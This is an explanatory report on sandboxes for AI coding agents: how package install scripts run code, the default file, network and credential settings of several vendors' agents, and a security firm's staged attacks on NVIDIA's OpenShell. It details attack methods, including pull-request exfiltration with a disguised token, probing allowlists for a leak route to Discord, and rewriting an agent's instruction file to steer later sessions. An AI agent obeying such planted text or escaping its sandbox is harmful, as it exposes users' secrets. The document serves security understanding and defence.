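# Malicious repositories and packages against AI agent sandboxes, and the limits of default configurations

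## How an agent sandbox works and how a package runs code inside it

An AI coding agent is a language model that does programming work by running commands, editing files and calling other programs as tools. Much of this work starts with material from strangers, any of which may be hostile. The agent copies a repository (a project's folder of code and documentation) from a site such as GitHub, then installs the packages, or ready-made pieces of code, that the project depends on. Several agent makers therefore run the agent's commands in a sandbox, which limits what a running process can read, write and connect to. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces these limits. The machine outside the sandbox, with the user's own files, tools and passwords, is called the host. How much a sandbox protects the host depends on its settings, especially the default ones.

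### From a request to a running command

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, the program around it that turns some of that text into action. Anthropic, which develops Claude, writes in its documentation that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." OpenAI's Codex CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI are also harnesses. A model cannot run anything on its own. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that a model sees examples of tool use in training and learns to propose similar calls, which another program has to execute.

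Suppose a user copies a project and types "set up this project". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in OpenAI's harness, and other harnesses work in much the same way. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the sandbox's rules, the name of the current folder and the user's message. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call. Its first call will probably be to read the README, the file that introduces the project. The harness reads the file, adds its contents to the prompt and queries the model again. The README includes a line about installing the dependencies with npm or pip, the standard package installers for JavaScript and Python, so the model replies with a shell command to install them. The harness checks the command against its permission rules, perhaps asks the user, and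 runs it. The harness then adds the output to the prompt, and the loop continues, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a final message.

The sandbox takes effect when the harness starts a shell command, and it covers that command and everything the command launches. The harness usually runs on the host and the model on the vendor's servers, so both are outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) specifies that Claude Code's restrictions extend to any script or program that a command spawns. This inheritance makes a sandbox useful against packages, because an installer starts programs that neither the user nor the model has named. The sandbox may not cover other tools. Codex's sandbox, according to Bolin, applies only to the harness's own shell tool. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting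 outside services to an agent, have to enforce their own limits.

### Files, network and privilege

File rules list the folders that a process may read and those it may change. Blocking writes outside the project folder stops a hostile program from adding itself to the user's startup files. The program can still read the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to servers, unless the rules also block reading them.

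Network rules govern egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox. Usually the sandbox has no direct network connection and can reach only an egress proxy running outside it. To download a package, a program requests a connection through the proxy to the registry, the server that stores packages (PyPI for Python, npm's own registry for JavaScript). If the registry's host name is on the proxy's allowlist, the list of permitted destinations, the proxy opens the connection and relays data both ways. If not, it refuses the connection or, in Claude Code's case, prompts the user. Because most of this traffic is encrypted, a simple proxy can identify the host but can detect very little about the data it relays. To inspect the contents, it would have to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again before sending it on.

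The proxy can also keep secrets out of the sandbox, a technique called credential masking. Xu and colleagues write that in OpenAI's hosted containers, the model and the container receive only placeholders for passwords and access tokens, and that the proxy inserts the real values into requests to approved destinations.

Anthropic argues that file and network restrictions each provide little protection without the other. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access can send out the SSH keys it has read, and one with unrestricted file access can gain network access by altering something that runs outside the sandbox.

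A process's privileges are the operations that the operating system allows it to perform. A program normally has all the rights of the user who started it, and one running as root, the administrator account, can change almost anything. A sandbox therefore withholds administrator rights, prevents its processes from acquiring them later, and can filter their requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. It must also block access to any service on the host that runs commands on request, because those commands would run outside the sandbox.

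Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the host. The lightest kind, such as bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS, both of which Claude Code uses, applies rules to one command and its descendants. A container gives its processes their own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs. These processes still run on the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let one of them escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. This stronger isolation uses more memory and takes longer to start. It also doesn't block permitted traffic, so malicious code in a virtual machine with an open internet connection can still send out any secrets stored there.

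### How installing a package runs code

In most ecosystems, installing a package can run code written by a stranger. On npm, a package's author can list commands under the names "preinstall", "install" and "postinstall", and npm runs them in that order through the system's shell. npm's *scripts* reference page notes that these can call any executable, not just JavaScript. Some packages get a compile step even without a script, because npm starts one when it finds a certain build file. The same page says the only valid use of install and preinstall scripts is compiling for the particular machine.

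A hostile package can be installed as a dependency of another package, or as a dependency of a dependency, without anyone choosing it by name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an earlier finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

Attackers like install scripts because installing a package runs them immediately. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a release's preinstall script unpacked and ran a program that collected cloud credentials, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI coding tools. The program then contacted fixed internet addresses and the Tor anonymity network, neither of which would be on a sensible allowlist.

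That same month npm changed its default. As of version 12, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm no longer runs scripts from dependencies unless the project has approved them, and it needs permission to fetch dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains the Git restriction: a configuration file inside a Git dependency could change which program npm ran as Git, even for a user who had switched scripts off. By GitHub's description, version 12 would have blocked an unapproved preinstall script, so the users exposed to the Jscrambler release were presumably those on older versions or those who had approved its script. SC Media, however, presents the release as having bypassed npm's new protections. A 2026 release of Node.js, the JavaScript runtime that comes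 bundled with npm, still included an older version, npm 11.19.0, from the series that warns about scripts but runs them anyway.

Python packages come as wheels or source distributions. A wheel is already built, and pip unpacks it without running its code. A source distribution has to be built first, and for many of these pip runs setup.py, a Python program that can contain any code its author chooses. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, compiles dependencies from source. If a package contains a file named build.rs, Cargo compiles and runs that file before it compiles the package, usually to locate system libraries or generate code. Downloading a package does not run build.rs, but an agent that sets up a Rust project will normally build the project too.

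Even with every install-time script disabled, a package's own code still runs when a program loads it. In Python, this code is usually in \_\_init\_\_.py, which runs on import. Datadog Security Labs' *Backdoored node-ipc npm releases steal developer credentials through DNS queries* (2026) describes three npm releases from May 2026 that had malicious code in the package's main file and used no install script. An agent is quite likely to run such code within the same task, because loading the package is the natural way to check that it installed correctly. The setup prompt in Bagmar and Saraf's experiments explicitly asked for that check.

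### A risk older than agents

In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed how to get code into large companies through a method called dependency confusion. Many companies keep private packages on internal registries. Birsan published packages with the same names on public registries, and the companies' own tools installed the public copies. Apple and Microsoft were among those affected, and Birsan earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw. The software developer Simon Willison (2021) explained in *Dependency Confusion* that when an option adds a second package index, pip, Python's package installer, checks both indexes and takes the highest version number it finds, so an attacker can give the public copy a very high one. Microsoft (2026) traced a more recent campaign of dozens of npm packages, published under three accounts but attributed to one operator, that combined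 dependency confusion with a postinstall script to survey developers' machines.

The same confusion affected PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in December 2022. Its nightly test builds relied on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and from December 25 to December 30 pip installed that one instead on Linux machines. According to PyTorch's notice, the malicious program gathered environment variables (where developers often store passwords), the contents of the SSH folder, and up to the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder, each under about 100 kilobytes. It sent them out as encrypted queries to the domain name system (DNS), the service that translates host names into addresses. The notice says the program ran only when some code imported the triton package, which PyTorch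 did not do by default, whereas Bagmar and Saraf write that the package stole data from anyone who ran the standard install.

No agent took part in either case. Developers who typed or pasted an install command used to look at it for a second or two before running it, and might notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar registry. Bagmar and Saraf credit this incidental review with having kept the risk survivable, though it was a weak check. They cite a measurement of 45,334 installations of deliberately misspelled packages in two weeks, and they found the option for an extra package index in more than 5,500 README files, so a line that adds one looks normal. An agent that reads the README and runs the command skips even this brief review. A harness can restore it by asking the user for approval, but users who face a long series of such requests stop reading them, a habit that Anthropic calls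 approval fatigue. Anthropic has since made "auto mode", which spares users most of these requests, the default on several Claude Code plans, as Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

### The attacker and the two ways in

The attacker considered here has no access to the victim's machine and no control over the registry or the harness. In Bagmar and Saraf's threat model, the attacker can publish packages, create repositories, propose changes to other people's repositories, and run a package server. A pull request (a proposed change) that touches only documentation may be enough, since reviewers tend to approve these with little scrutiny. The attacker then waits for an agent to fetch the material.

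One way to attack an agent is to plant instructions in material its model will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that language models follow instructions in whatever they read because the user's request and a stranger's web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions carry authority. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, which Willison reproduces in *Codex agent internet access*, a bug report asks the agent to run a short script and report the output, and the script sends the project's latest commit to an outside server. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents and found at least one opening for indirect injection in each. Attackers can plant the instructions in ordinary project files, including those in a third-party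 module that an otherwise legitimate repository has pulled in.

The other way in is code that runs regardless of what the model decides. Once an install script starts, the model's training and judgement cannot affect it, and the only output the model receives may be a normal message that the installation succeeded. An agent needs defences against both routes, because a model that resists every injected instruction can still install a malicious package, and even a perfect package filter would not block instructions hidden in a bug report.

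Attackers can combine malicious package code with text that manipulates the agent. In Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, documentation with no visibly malicious request leads the agent to a bad package. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Developers Under Siege As 'TrapDoor' Malware Hits Supply Chain* (2026) reports the security firm Socket's findings on a campaign of more than 34 packages across npm, PyPI and Rust's registry. The packages contained both credential-stealing code and hidden instructions meant to get AI assistants to run a supposed security scan that would send out the developer's secrets.

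### Three conditions for theft

Willison's 2025 essay names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If any one is missing, the theft fails. An image request or a link the user clicks is enough to send the data out, because the URL can contain the stolen information.

Willison was writing about models that obey planted text, but his conditions apply equally to a malicious install script, with the package as the untrusted content. The conditions cover only data theft. A package can also do damage without access to any secrets, by mining cryptocurrency or quietly altering the project's code.

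Setting up an unfamiliar project necessarily brings in untrusted content, so a sandbox has to limit the other two conditions, access to private data and a way to send it out. File rules and credential masking can keep private data out of reach, except for the project itself, which the agent needs to read. Network rules can restrict outbound connections, but they can seldom block all of them during installation, because the installer has to reach a registry.

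## What current agent sandboxes allow by default

A coding agent's default sandbox can be permissive in three ways. It may be off. It may be on, but with rules so broad that a hostile install script can still read most files or reach many hosts. Or it may have strict rules that cover only some of the processes the agent starts. Claude Code's local sandbox is permissive in all three ways. It is off at installation, lets commands read nearly every file once it is on, and does not cover the harness's own file tools.

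Turning a sandbox on takes one setting. Narrowing its rules requires a list of files and hosts that somebody has to maintain. Covering processes that run outside the sandbox usually means moving the whole agent into a container or virtual machine.

### On the user's own machine

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both run on a developer's computer, and on macOS and Linux both build their sandboxes from the same operating-system tools, but their defaults are nearly opposite. As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user runs a command or edits a settings file, and it isn't available on native Windows. Codex's sandbox is on from the first session and has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026.

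With its sandbox off, Claude Code relies on its permission system to keep a project's install commands from accessing the rest of the computer. That system checks the text of each command before it runs. In auto mode, a separate model called the classifier does this. Either way, an ordinary npm install looks the same whether or not the package is malicious.

Both sandboxes allow broad file reads by default. Claude Code's lets a command read the entire computer except for a few denied directories, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. There is no built-in list of credentials to withhold, so a user who wants to hide the SSH folder or an access token has to name each one. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026 or earlier) explains that Codex allows broad reads because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings outside the project, and many ordinary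 tasks would fail without them. OpenAI acknowledges that configuration files containing API keys may be readable too.

Write access is much narrower. Both products let commands change files in the project folder and temporary folders, except for certain project configuration files that could loosen the sandbox later. Codex has three modes: read-only, workspace-write, and danger-full-access, which removes the sandbox. Codex recommends workspace-write when it starts in a folder under version control and read-only in any other folder.

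Neither default does much to keep private data out of reach, so protecting it depends heavily on the network rules. Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty. When the harness asks about a new host, the user can allow it for the session or permanently. Over weeks of ordinary work, the list grows through individual approvals rather than according to a plan. In auto mode, the model lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. An approved host stays open only while that command runs. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the sandbox allows any host unless the user has locked the list or specifically denied that host.

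By default, Codex blocks the network, and the agent must ask before it runs a command that needs a connection, such as a package install. This is the strictest default of any local agent described here. A user who tires of the requests can turn on network access in the configuration file, but commands then get unrestricted outbound access unless the user has also enabled a separate proxy feature, which was off by default in May. OpenAI's *Permissions* (July 2026) describes similar behavior in the newer permission profiles, where a profile with the network enabled has full access until someone writes domain rules for it. A Codex user who changes one setting may therefore end up with a more open network than a Claude Code user who approves hosts one at a time.

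Codex's web search tool has separate settings from its network access, so text from strangers can reach the model even while the network is off. By default, the tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, not live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injected instructions but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

#### Leaving the sandbox

Claude Code runs some commands outside the sandbox even when the user has turned it on. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may retry it with a parameter that disables the restrictions. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, and in bypass mode it runs without review. An existing permission rule can also approve the retry without a prompt. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "curl",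 a common download tool, also allows those commands to run outside the sandbox. The strict sandbox mode setting turns these retries off.

Users can also permanently exempt particular commands from the sandbox. A repository can do the same through a settings file that comes with the project, even if the code comes from a stranger. If an administrator makes the sandbox compulsory, Claude Code ignores the repository's exemptions. Anthropic has been restricting what project settings can do. Before version 2.1.285, they could turn unsandboxed retries back on for a user who had disabled them.

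The two products also behave differently when the sandbox cannot start. Claude Code fails open, meaning it continues without the sandbox. On Linux, its sandbox needs bubblewrap and a network relay called socat, which the user may have to install. If either is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has changed a setting to make it exit. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, a default security policy also prevents bubblewrap from setting up its isolation until the user adds an exception. Codex fails closed. On macOS, it refuses to run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the chosen policy, and on Linux and Windows it refuses policies that the available sandbox does not support.

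#### Processes outside the boundary

Claude Code's own tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules, not the sandbox's rules, so a rule that hides a folder from sandboxed commands does not hide it from the Read tool. Hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set moments, and MCP servers on the user's machine have the user's full access. OpenAI's profiles do not cover MCP servers, connected apps, browser tools or any command the user has approved for extra access.

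Users can close this gap with the sandbox runtime, the software beneath Anthropic's sandbox, which Anthropic also publishes as a separate program. It can enclose the entire Claude Code process along with its hooks and MCP servers. When used this way, the runtime denies all network access until the user configures it, according to Anthropic's description in November 2026. However, it is still a research preview, and users have to know that it exists.

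### In the vendors' clouds

A cloud session runs on a machine that the vendor provides, away from the user's own files. An attacker who takes control of the session can still steal the project and any passwords or tokens the user has supplied, so the most important defaults are those for the network and credentials.

#### Network access while the agent works

Codex cloud has the strictest documented default for this stage. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, as of May 2026, the agent had no internet access unless the user enabled it for that environment. Users who enabled it could start with an empty allowlist, allow everything, or choose a preset called "Common dependencies", which contained 71 domains, including npm, PyPI, GitHub, GitLab, Docker, Ubuntu, google.com and azure.com. They could also restrict requests to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which programs normally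 use to fetch data or ask about it. Codex then blocked methods that send data, such as POST and PUT. Even with this restriction, a GET request can carry a secret in its URL.

As of November 2026, new environments in Claude Code on the web have "Limited" network access by default, with a box labelled "Allow package managers" already checked. The box allows access to much more than package managers. In July 2026, when the same default was called "Trusted", Anthropic's allowlist had about 200 entries, including the registries for a dozen or so languages, three code-hosting sites, container registries, Linux distributions, monitoring services, and every subdomain of amazonaws.com and googleapis.com. Those two wildcards cover addresses controlled by Amazon's and Google's customers as well as by the companies themselves. By November the list also included every subdomain of Cloudflare's storage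 service. Users can clear the box and list only the domains that a project needs, or choose "None".

As of August 2026, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent also has a firewall and a recommended allowlist turned on by default. The list covers operating-system packages, container registries, certificate authorities, package registries for twelve languages, and the download sites for a browser-testing tool's browsers. The firewall always permits the GitHub hosts that Copilot needs. When it blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request, so a reviewer has some chance of noticing a package that tried to contact its author.

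A custom rule in Copilot's firewall can allow a single path on a host, such as one project's folder on an internal registry. A rule for a domain also allows all its subdomains. Since April 2026, organisation administrators have been able to impose firewall settings on all their repositories, as described in GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Unless they do, each repository's administrators can extend the allowlist or switch the firewall off.

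The web version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, offers three levels of internet access. The narrowest, "Connections access only", lets the agent copy repositories from GitHub and GitLab and open pull requests. Kiro's documentation, updated on October 2, 2026, describes this level as the minimum the sandbox needs to work and recommends it for tasks that need no outside packages. "Common dependencies" adds registries and development tools, and "Open internet" removes the restriction. Users can also write their own list of allowed sites. The documentation's page on internet access does not specify a default.

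#### Network access during setup

Restrictions that apply only while the agent is working cannot stop an install script that has already run. In Codex cloud, setup scripts ran with full internet access before the agent started, and Codex could automatically install dependencies for projects that use common package managers, including npm and pip. OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, as of April 2026, adds that user-configured secrets were available only to setup scripts and that Codex removed them before the agent phase.

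This arrangement protects secrets well against a model that obeys planted instructions, because the secrets are removed and the network is turned off before the model starts work. It offers little protection against a malicious dependency, whose install script runs during setup with access to the user's secrets and an open internet connection. This satisfies all three of Willison's conditions for theft. Ordinary environment variables, unlike secrets, remained available for the whole task.

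*Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026), a forum post, announced OpenAI's relaunch of the service on September 30, 2026, so some of these defaults may have changed. Users now prepare an environment once, and every later task starts from it in its own workspace. According to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), Codex itself inspects the project, works out which packages and tools it needs, and tests the setup before the user publishes it. If the agent now does the setup, the older split between a setup script with internet access and an agent without it may no longer hold in the same form.

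Copilot's firewall has a similar gap. It applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, and GitHub says it does not cover MCP servers or the setup steps that a user configures. A project that installs its dependencies in those steps therefore does so without the firewall. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and advises against treating it as a comprehensive security measure.

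In Anthropic's Claude Code on the web, a setup script runs as root inside the virtual machine, but under the environment's ordinary network level, so by default it can reach only the hosts on the allowlist. It runs before the environment's variables are set and before the proxy that adds stored secrets to requests connects, so a malicious install script would find much less to steal than in Codex's setup phase. However, Anthropic saves a snapshot of the disk after setup and starts new sessions from it for about seven days, so a program planted during setup could run in a later session that has the variables.

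#### Credentials and exempt traffic

Claude Code on the web keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine, and a proxy adds it to requests to GitHub. The proxy allows GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and it rejects branch deletions. It does not restrict which branches the agent may push to, so the user has to set that limit on GitHub.

Users can store other keys as network secrets, which a proxy adds to requests after they leave the machine. The proxy never attaches these secrets to requests to the main public package registries. If a user instead enters a key as an ordinary environment variable, any command in the session can read it, and so can anyone else who uses the environment.

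The allowlist does not apply to all traffic. GitHub traffic uses a separate route, even when the user has chosen "None". Connections to MCP services go through Anthropic's servers, and adding a network secret for a host lets the session reach that host even if it is not on the allowlist. These exemptions are mostly deliberate and useful, but they mean that the list of domains does not show everywhere a session can connect.

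### Sandboxes sold or published separately

Docker and NVIDIA make sandboxes that can run other companies' agents. Docker Sandboxes gives the agent a virtual machine where it can install anything, run its own containers, and use sudo to get administrator rights. Docker's *Default security posture*, as of November 2026, describes this as full control inside the machine. Docker blocks access from the virtual machine to other sandboxes and to host files outside the mounted project folder. The agent can write to everything in that folder, including build scripts and Git hooks, which the user may later run on the host.

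Docker's sandbox blocks outbound connections unless a rule allows the destination, and its internal resolver applies the same policy to DNS queries. The malicious torchtriton package and the backdoored node-ipc releases both sent stolen data through DNS queries, so a sandbox that filtered only web traffic could have missed the theft. In May 2026, the sandbox blocked UDP, which DNS and some other services use, and users could not unblock it. By November, Docker had added an experimental setting that lets users allow UDP to chosen destinations. The sandbox has no credentials unless the user provides them, and a proxy on the host adds the provided credentials to outgoing requests.

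Docker asks new users to choose a network policy the first time the program starts, so even a default setup involves a choice. Docker's *Policies*, as of May 2026, lists three options. "Open" allows all traffic. "Balanced" blocks everything except a list of AI services, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. "Locked Down" blocks even the connection to the model's maker, so the agent cannot work until the user adds rules. Docker says it blocks all traffic that no rule allows. This is accurate for all three policies, but "Open" consists of one rule that allows every destination.

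NVIDIA's OpenShell also blocks connections by default and ties each permission to a program. NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* (2026), updated on March 18, describes policy blocks that each contain a list of destinations and a list of programs. OpenShell allows a connection only if the destination and the program appear in the same block. A rule that lets Git reach GitHub therefore doesn't give access to an unrelated program from a malicious package. For some web services, OpenShell can also decrypt traffic and check each request against rules about paths. NVIDIA's page is promotional and reports no tests, so it shows what the design is meant to do but not how well it works. Whoever supplies the policy also has to know which programs a normal installation runs.

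### The defaults side by side

The table lists the default settings, with the date of the documentation for each. A dash means the vendor documentation cited above gives no default. For the cloud services, the last column covers the network controls, since a session that fails to start has no access to the user's machine anyway.

| Product | On by default? | Network | Readable files | Credentials | What runs outside | If the sandbox cannot start |
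|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local (October 2026) | No | Once on: no domains at first; grows by approval | Nearly the whole computer | Readable unless the user lists them | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks, approved retries | Runs commands unsandboxed |
| Codex, local (May to November 2026) | Yes | Off | Most of the computer | Readable if stored in ordinary files | MCP servers, connected apps, browser tools, approved commands | Refuses the command |
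| Claude Code on the web (November 2026) | Yes | Registries, code hosts, cloud platforms and others | The virtual machine, with a copy of the project | GitHub token stays outside; environment variables readable | GitHub and MCP traffic bypasses the allowlist | — |
| Codex cloud (May 2026, before the relaunch) | Yes | Full during setup; none for the agent | The container | Secrets during setup only; environment variables throughout | Setup runs before the network limits apply | — |
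| Copilot cloud agent (August 2026) | Yes | Recommended allowlist | Firewall sets no file rules | — | Setup steps and MCP servers | — |
| Docker Sandboxes (May and November 2026) | Yes, for agents started through it | Refused without a rule; user picks a policy at first start | The virtual machine and the mounted project | None unless supplied; proxy adds them | Project files persist on the host | — |
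| NVIDIA OpenShell (March 2026) | Yes, for agents started through it | Refused unless a rule matches both program and host | — | — | — | — |
| Kiro Web (October 2026) | Yes | Three levels; default not named | — | — | — | — |

No product is strictest in every column. Codex's local sandbox has the tightest network default, but its commands can read most of the user's files. Docker's commands can read far fewer files, but "Balanced" lets them send data to more places. The comparison also depends on the attacker's route. Codex cloud's offline agent phase is a strong defence against planted instructions, but its earlier setup phase is connected and is one of the weaker arrangements against a malicious install script.

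### What the allowlists share

When a user permits network access through a ready-made list, most of these products open the same group of destinations. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Kiro's lists all include npm, PyPI, GitHub, GitLab and container registries. Copilot's recommended list covers the registries, and its firewall separately permits GitHub hosts. Docker's "Balanced" policy covers the same categories. Kiro's "Common dependencies" preset has the same name as OpenAI's and contains all 71 domains in OpenAI's version, plus two Amazon domains.

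The lists overlap because installers need these sites. Users of the stricter products gradually end up with much the same list. Claude Code's local list is empty only until the first installation, and a Codex user must approve the connection or enable the network before the agent can install packages.

Many of these sites also accept uploads from anyone with an account. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com permits access to everything on it, including other users' content. Anthropic warns that attackers can use the same domain to send out stolen data.

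## The view that an allowlist cannot contain a hijacked agent

A sandbox rule that lets an agent reach GitHub also lets a malicious package reach GitHub, where the package's author may have an account. Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI agents, sees this as a weakness of allowlists in general that a better list would not fix. *Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) supports the claim with two attacks that Lasso staged against OpenShell, the NVIDIA sandbox whose rules tie each destination to named programs. In both attacks, data left the sandbox even though OpenShell enforced its rules correctly.

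### The software Lasso tested

Lasso ran OpenShell as part of NemoClaw, NVIDIA's kit for running OpenClaw, an always-on assistant that writes code and reads personal files. NVIDIA (2026) released NemoClaw as an early preview on March 16 and describes it as alpha software that is not ready for production. Lasso published its findings on April 23, so the product it tested had been out for less than six weeks.

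NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in an isolated container. The agent can write to its working folder and a temporary folder but not to system folders, and its traffic must pass through OpenShell's gateway. When a program tries to reach an unlisted host, OpenShell blocks the connection and asks the user whether to allow it.

An early version of NVIDIA's *Network Policies* lists the destinations that needed no such approval. The sandbox could download from the npm registry but not upload to it. Git and gh, GitHub's command-line tool, could send any type of request to any address on github.com, and gh could also create, change and delete data through GitHub's API. The default policy therefore gave the sandbox write access to a site where anyone can own a repository.

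Lasso chose OpenClaw's configuration file as its example target because it held the agent's credentials and API keys in plain text. Pearl notes that an attacker could take any other file the OpenClaw process can read.

### Stealing a file through a pull request

In the first attack, the user asks OpenClaw to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from a GitHub repository. The user may name the repository, or OpenClaw may find it while looking for a starting point. OpenClaw copies the repository and follows the README's instruction to run `npm install`. npm then runs the repository's `postinstall` script.

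The script reads the configuration file and uses gh to open a pull request against a repository the attacker owns, with the file's contents in the proposed change. OpenShell's policy allows gh to contact GitHub, so the pull request goes through, and the attacker only has to read it.

Opening a pull request requires a GitHub login, and the attacker can't be sure that the victim has set one up, so Lasso's script carried the attacker's own access token. Credential masking protects the user's GitHub token by keeping it outside the sandbox, but it doesn't stop the script from opening a pull request with the attacker's token.

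The token also made the attack easier to detect. GitHub detected it in an early version of the script and revoked it, and OpenClaw flagged the script as malicious and refused to run it. After Lasso disguised the token, GitHub did not detect it, and OpenClaw ran the installation, recognising the script as malicious only when the credentials were already on GitHub. A late warning still has some value, because the user can replace the stolen keys. Pearl describes single demonstrations and gives no count of attempts, so the study cannot show how often OpenClaw would catch either version.

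### A recurring job and altered instructions

The second attack starts with a package that Lasso published on npm. The user asks OpenClaw to use it in a project, and OpenClaw installs it. The package's postinstall script copies itself to another folder and registers a recurring job with OpenClaw. The malicious code then runs every few minutes, even if the user deletes the package.

The script next tries the configured destinations with different programs and records which combinations the sandbox allows. In Lasso's sandbox, Node.js could reach the chat service Discord, so the script used Node.js to send the last 30 lines of the command history to Lasso's Discord server. Pearl says the script could have sent environment variables, API keys or the configuration file in the same way. Sandboxed programs can also read OpenShell's record of outgoing connections, so a script could learn more about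 the policy over time.

Trial and error of this kind should leave traces. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell logs each blocked connection and displays the host and program involved. A user or a monitoring program could act on a burst of refusals soon after an installation. Pearl reports that OpenClaw itself never raised an alarm, but does not say whether the blocked attempts appeared on the user's screen.

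Before sending the command history, the script also added an instruction to SOUL.md, a text file that defines how OpenClaw should behave. OpenClaw reads this file at the start of every session, as TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* explains, so the instruction carries over into unrelated work. Pearl suggests that an attacker could use it to tell the agent to prefer the attacker's packages in future searches, or to mislead the user about the security of the sandbox. The script could also change the agent's skills, hooks and stored memories.

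Prompt injection usually starts with planted text that leads the agent to run something harmful. Here, the code runs first, and a single run plants text that influences the model from then on. Network rules cannot stop the code from planting this text, because changing a local file requires no connection.

File rules can block some changes that an allowlist cannot. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, an earlier 2026 guide to NemoClaw, the folder with OpenClaw's configuration is writable by default, but the "shields up" command makes it read-only. The lock also covers the agent's workspace, memory, skills, hooks and scheduled jobs. Running this command after setup would probably have blocked both the recurring job and the change to SOUL.md, but not the theft of data during installation. NVIDIA recommended the lock for always-on assistants that handle sensitive work and considered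 the writable default appropriate for development.

Pearl told TechTalks that letting users tell an agent to update its own instructions is a core feature of agent products, and that moving those edits to a separate tool that the agent can't access would make the products safer but slower and clumsier to use.

### What the manual changes made possible

Lasso changed four things by hand before its tests. Pearl presents these changes as repairs to an unfinished product and says later versions had already fixed three of the problems. The changes matter to different parts of the attacks.

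| Lasso's change | What depended on it | What NVIDIA did later |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed connections to OpenAI's API | OpenClaw's use of Lasso's own OpenAI key | Kept keys for OpenAI and several other providers outside the sandbox |
| Let Node.js reach Discord | The leak of the command history | Included Node.js when a user enables Discord, which is off by default |
| Let Node.js reach the npm registry | Downloading the malicious npm package | Added this to the baseline policy, then moved it to an optional group of rules that is on by default |
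| Installed gh | The pull request | Removed gh from the optional GitHub rules, which now name only Git |

Neither leak would have happened exactly as shown in an unmodified installation. But an unmodified installation couldn't do much ordinary development, because a mismatch in the npm rule interfered with installing packages. Any user would have had to fix that rule.

That gh was not installed is a weak objection to the first attack, because NVIDIA's policy already gave gh access to GitHub and many developers would have installed it. Git was available and had equally broad access to github.com, so a script could probably have sent the file to the attacker's repository without gh. Lasso did not demonstrate this, but the default policy had no rule against it.

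The Discord leak required a configuration further from the default. A user had to want Discord and then repair its rule, which did not work because it named no programs. NVIDIA's early policy listed Telegram, another messaging service, as open to every program. If that rule worked as documented, the script could have used Telegram without any repair. But the rule had the same form as the broken Discord rule, so it may not have worked either.

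The OpenAI change could have affected what an attacker could steal. Pearl treats the missing host as a bug, but according to NVIDIA's early documentation, the sandbox was meant to reach outside model providers through OpenShell's gateway, not directly. A direct connection presumably required a real OpenAI key inside the sandbox, where the install script could read it. NVIDIA now warns in *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* that adding a model provider's host to the network policy bypasses the protection for keys. The configuration file also held OpenClaw's own credentials, so the first attack would have yielded those even without the OpenAI change.

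### Lasso's argument and NVIDIA's reply

"No policy was violated; the sandbox behaved exactly as configured," Pearl writes. Pearl argues that a useful agent has to install packages with npm, run code with Node.js, and fetch and share code with Git, and that an attacker can use the same programs for theft. Blocking one route achieves little, because an attacker who loses Discord can use gh instead, and vice versa. Each new integration adds another route. Because a rule specifies only a host and a program, one that permits a developer's pull request also permits a thief's. Pearl concludes that a fixed allowlist is "fundamentally insufficient" and that something has to judge what the agent is trying to accomplish.

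The pull request shows a limit of OpenShell's program rules. These rules stop a malicious package that brings its own network tool, but a package can call a tool that the policy already permits. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell uses the kernel to identify the connecting program, examines the programs that launched it, and compares a fingerprint of the file to detect tampering. These checks would confirm that gh was genuine but would not reveal that an attacker was using it.

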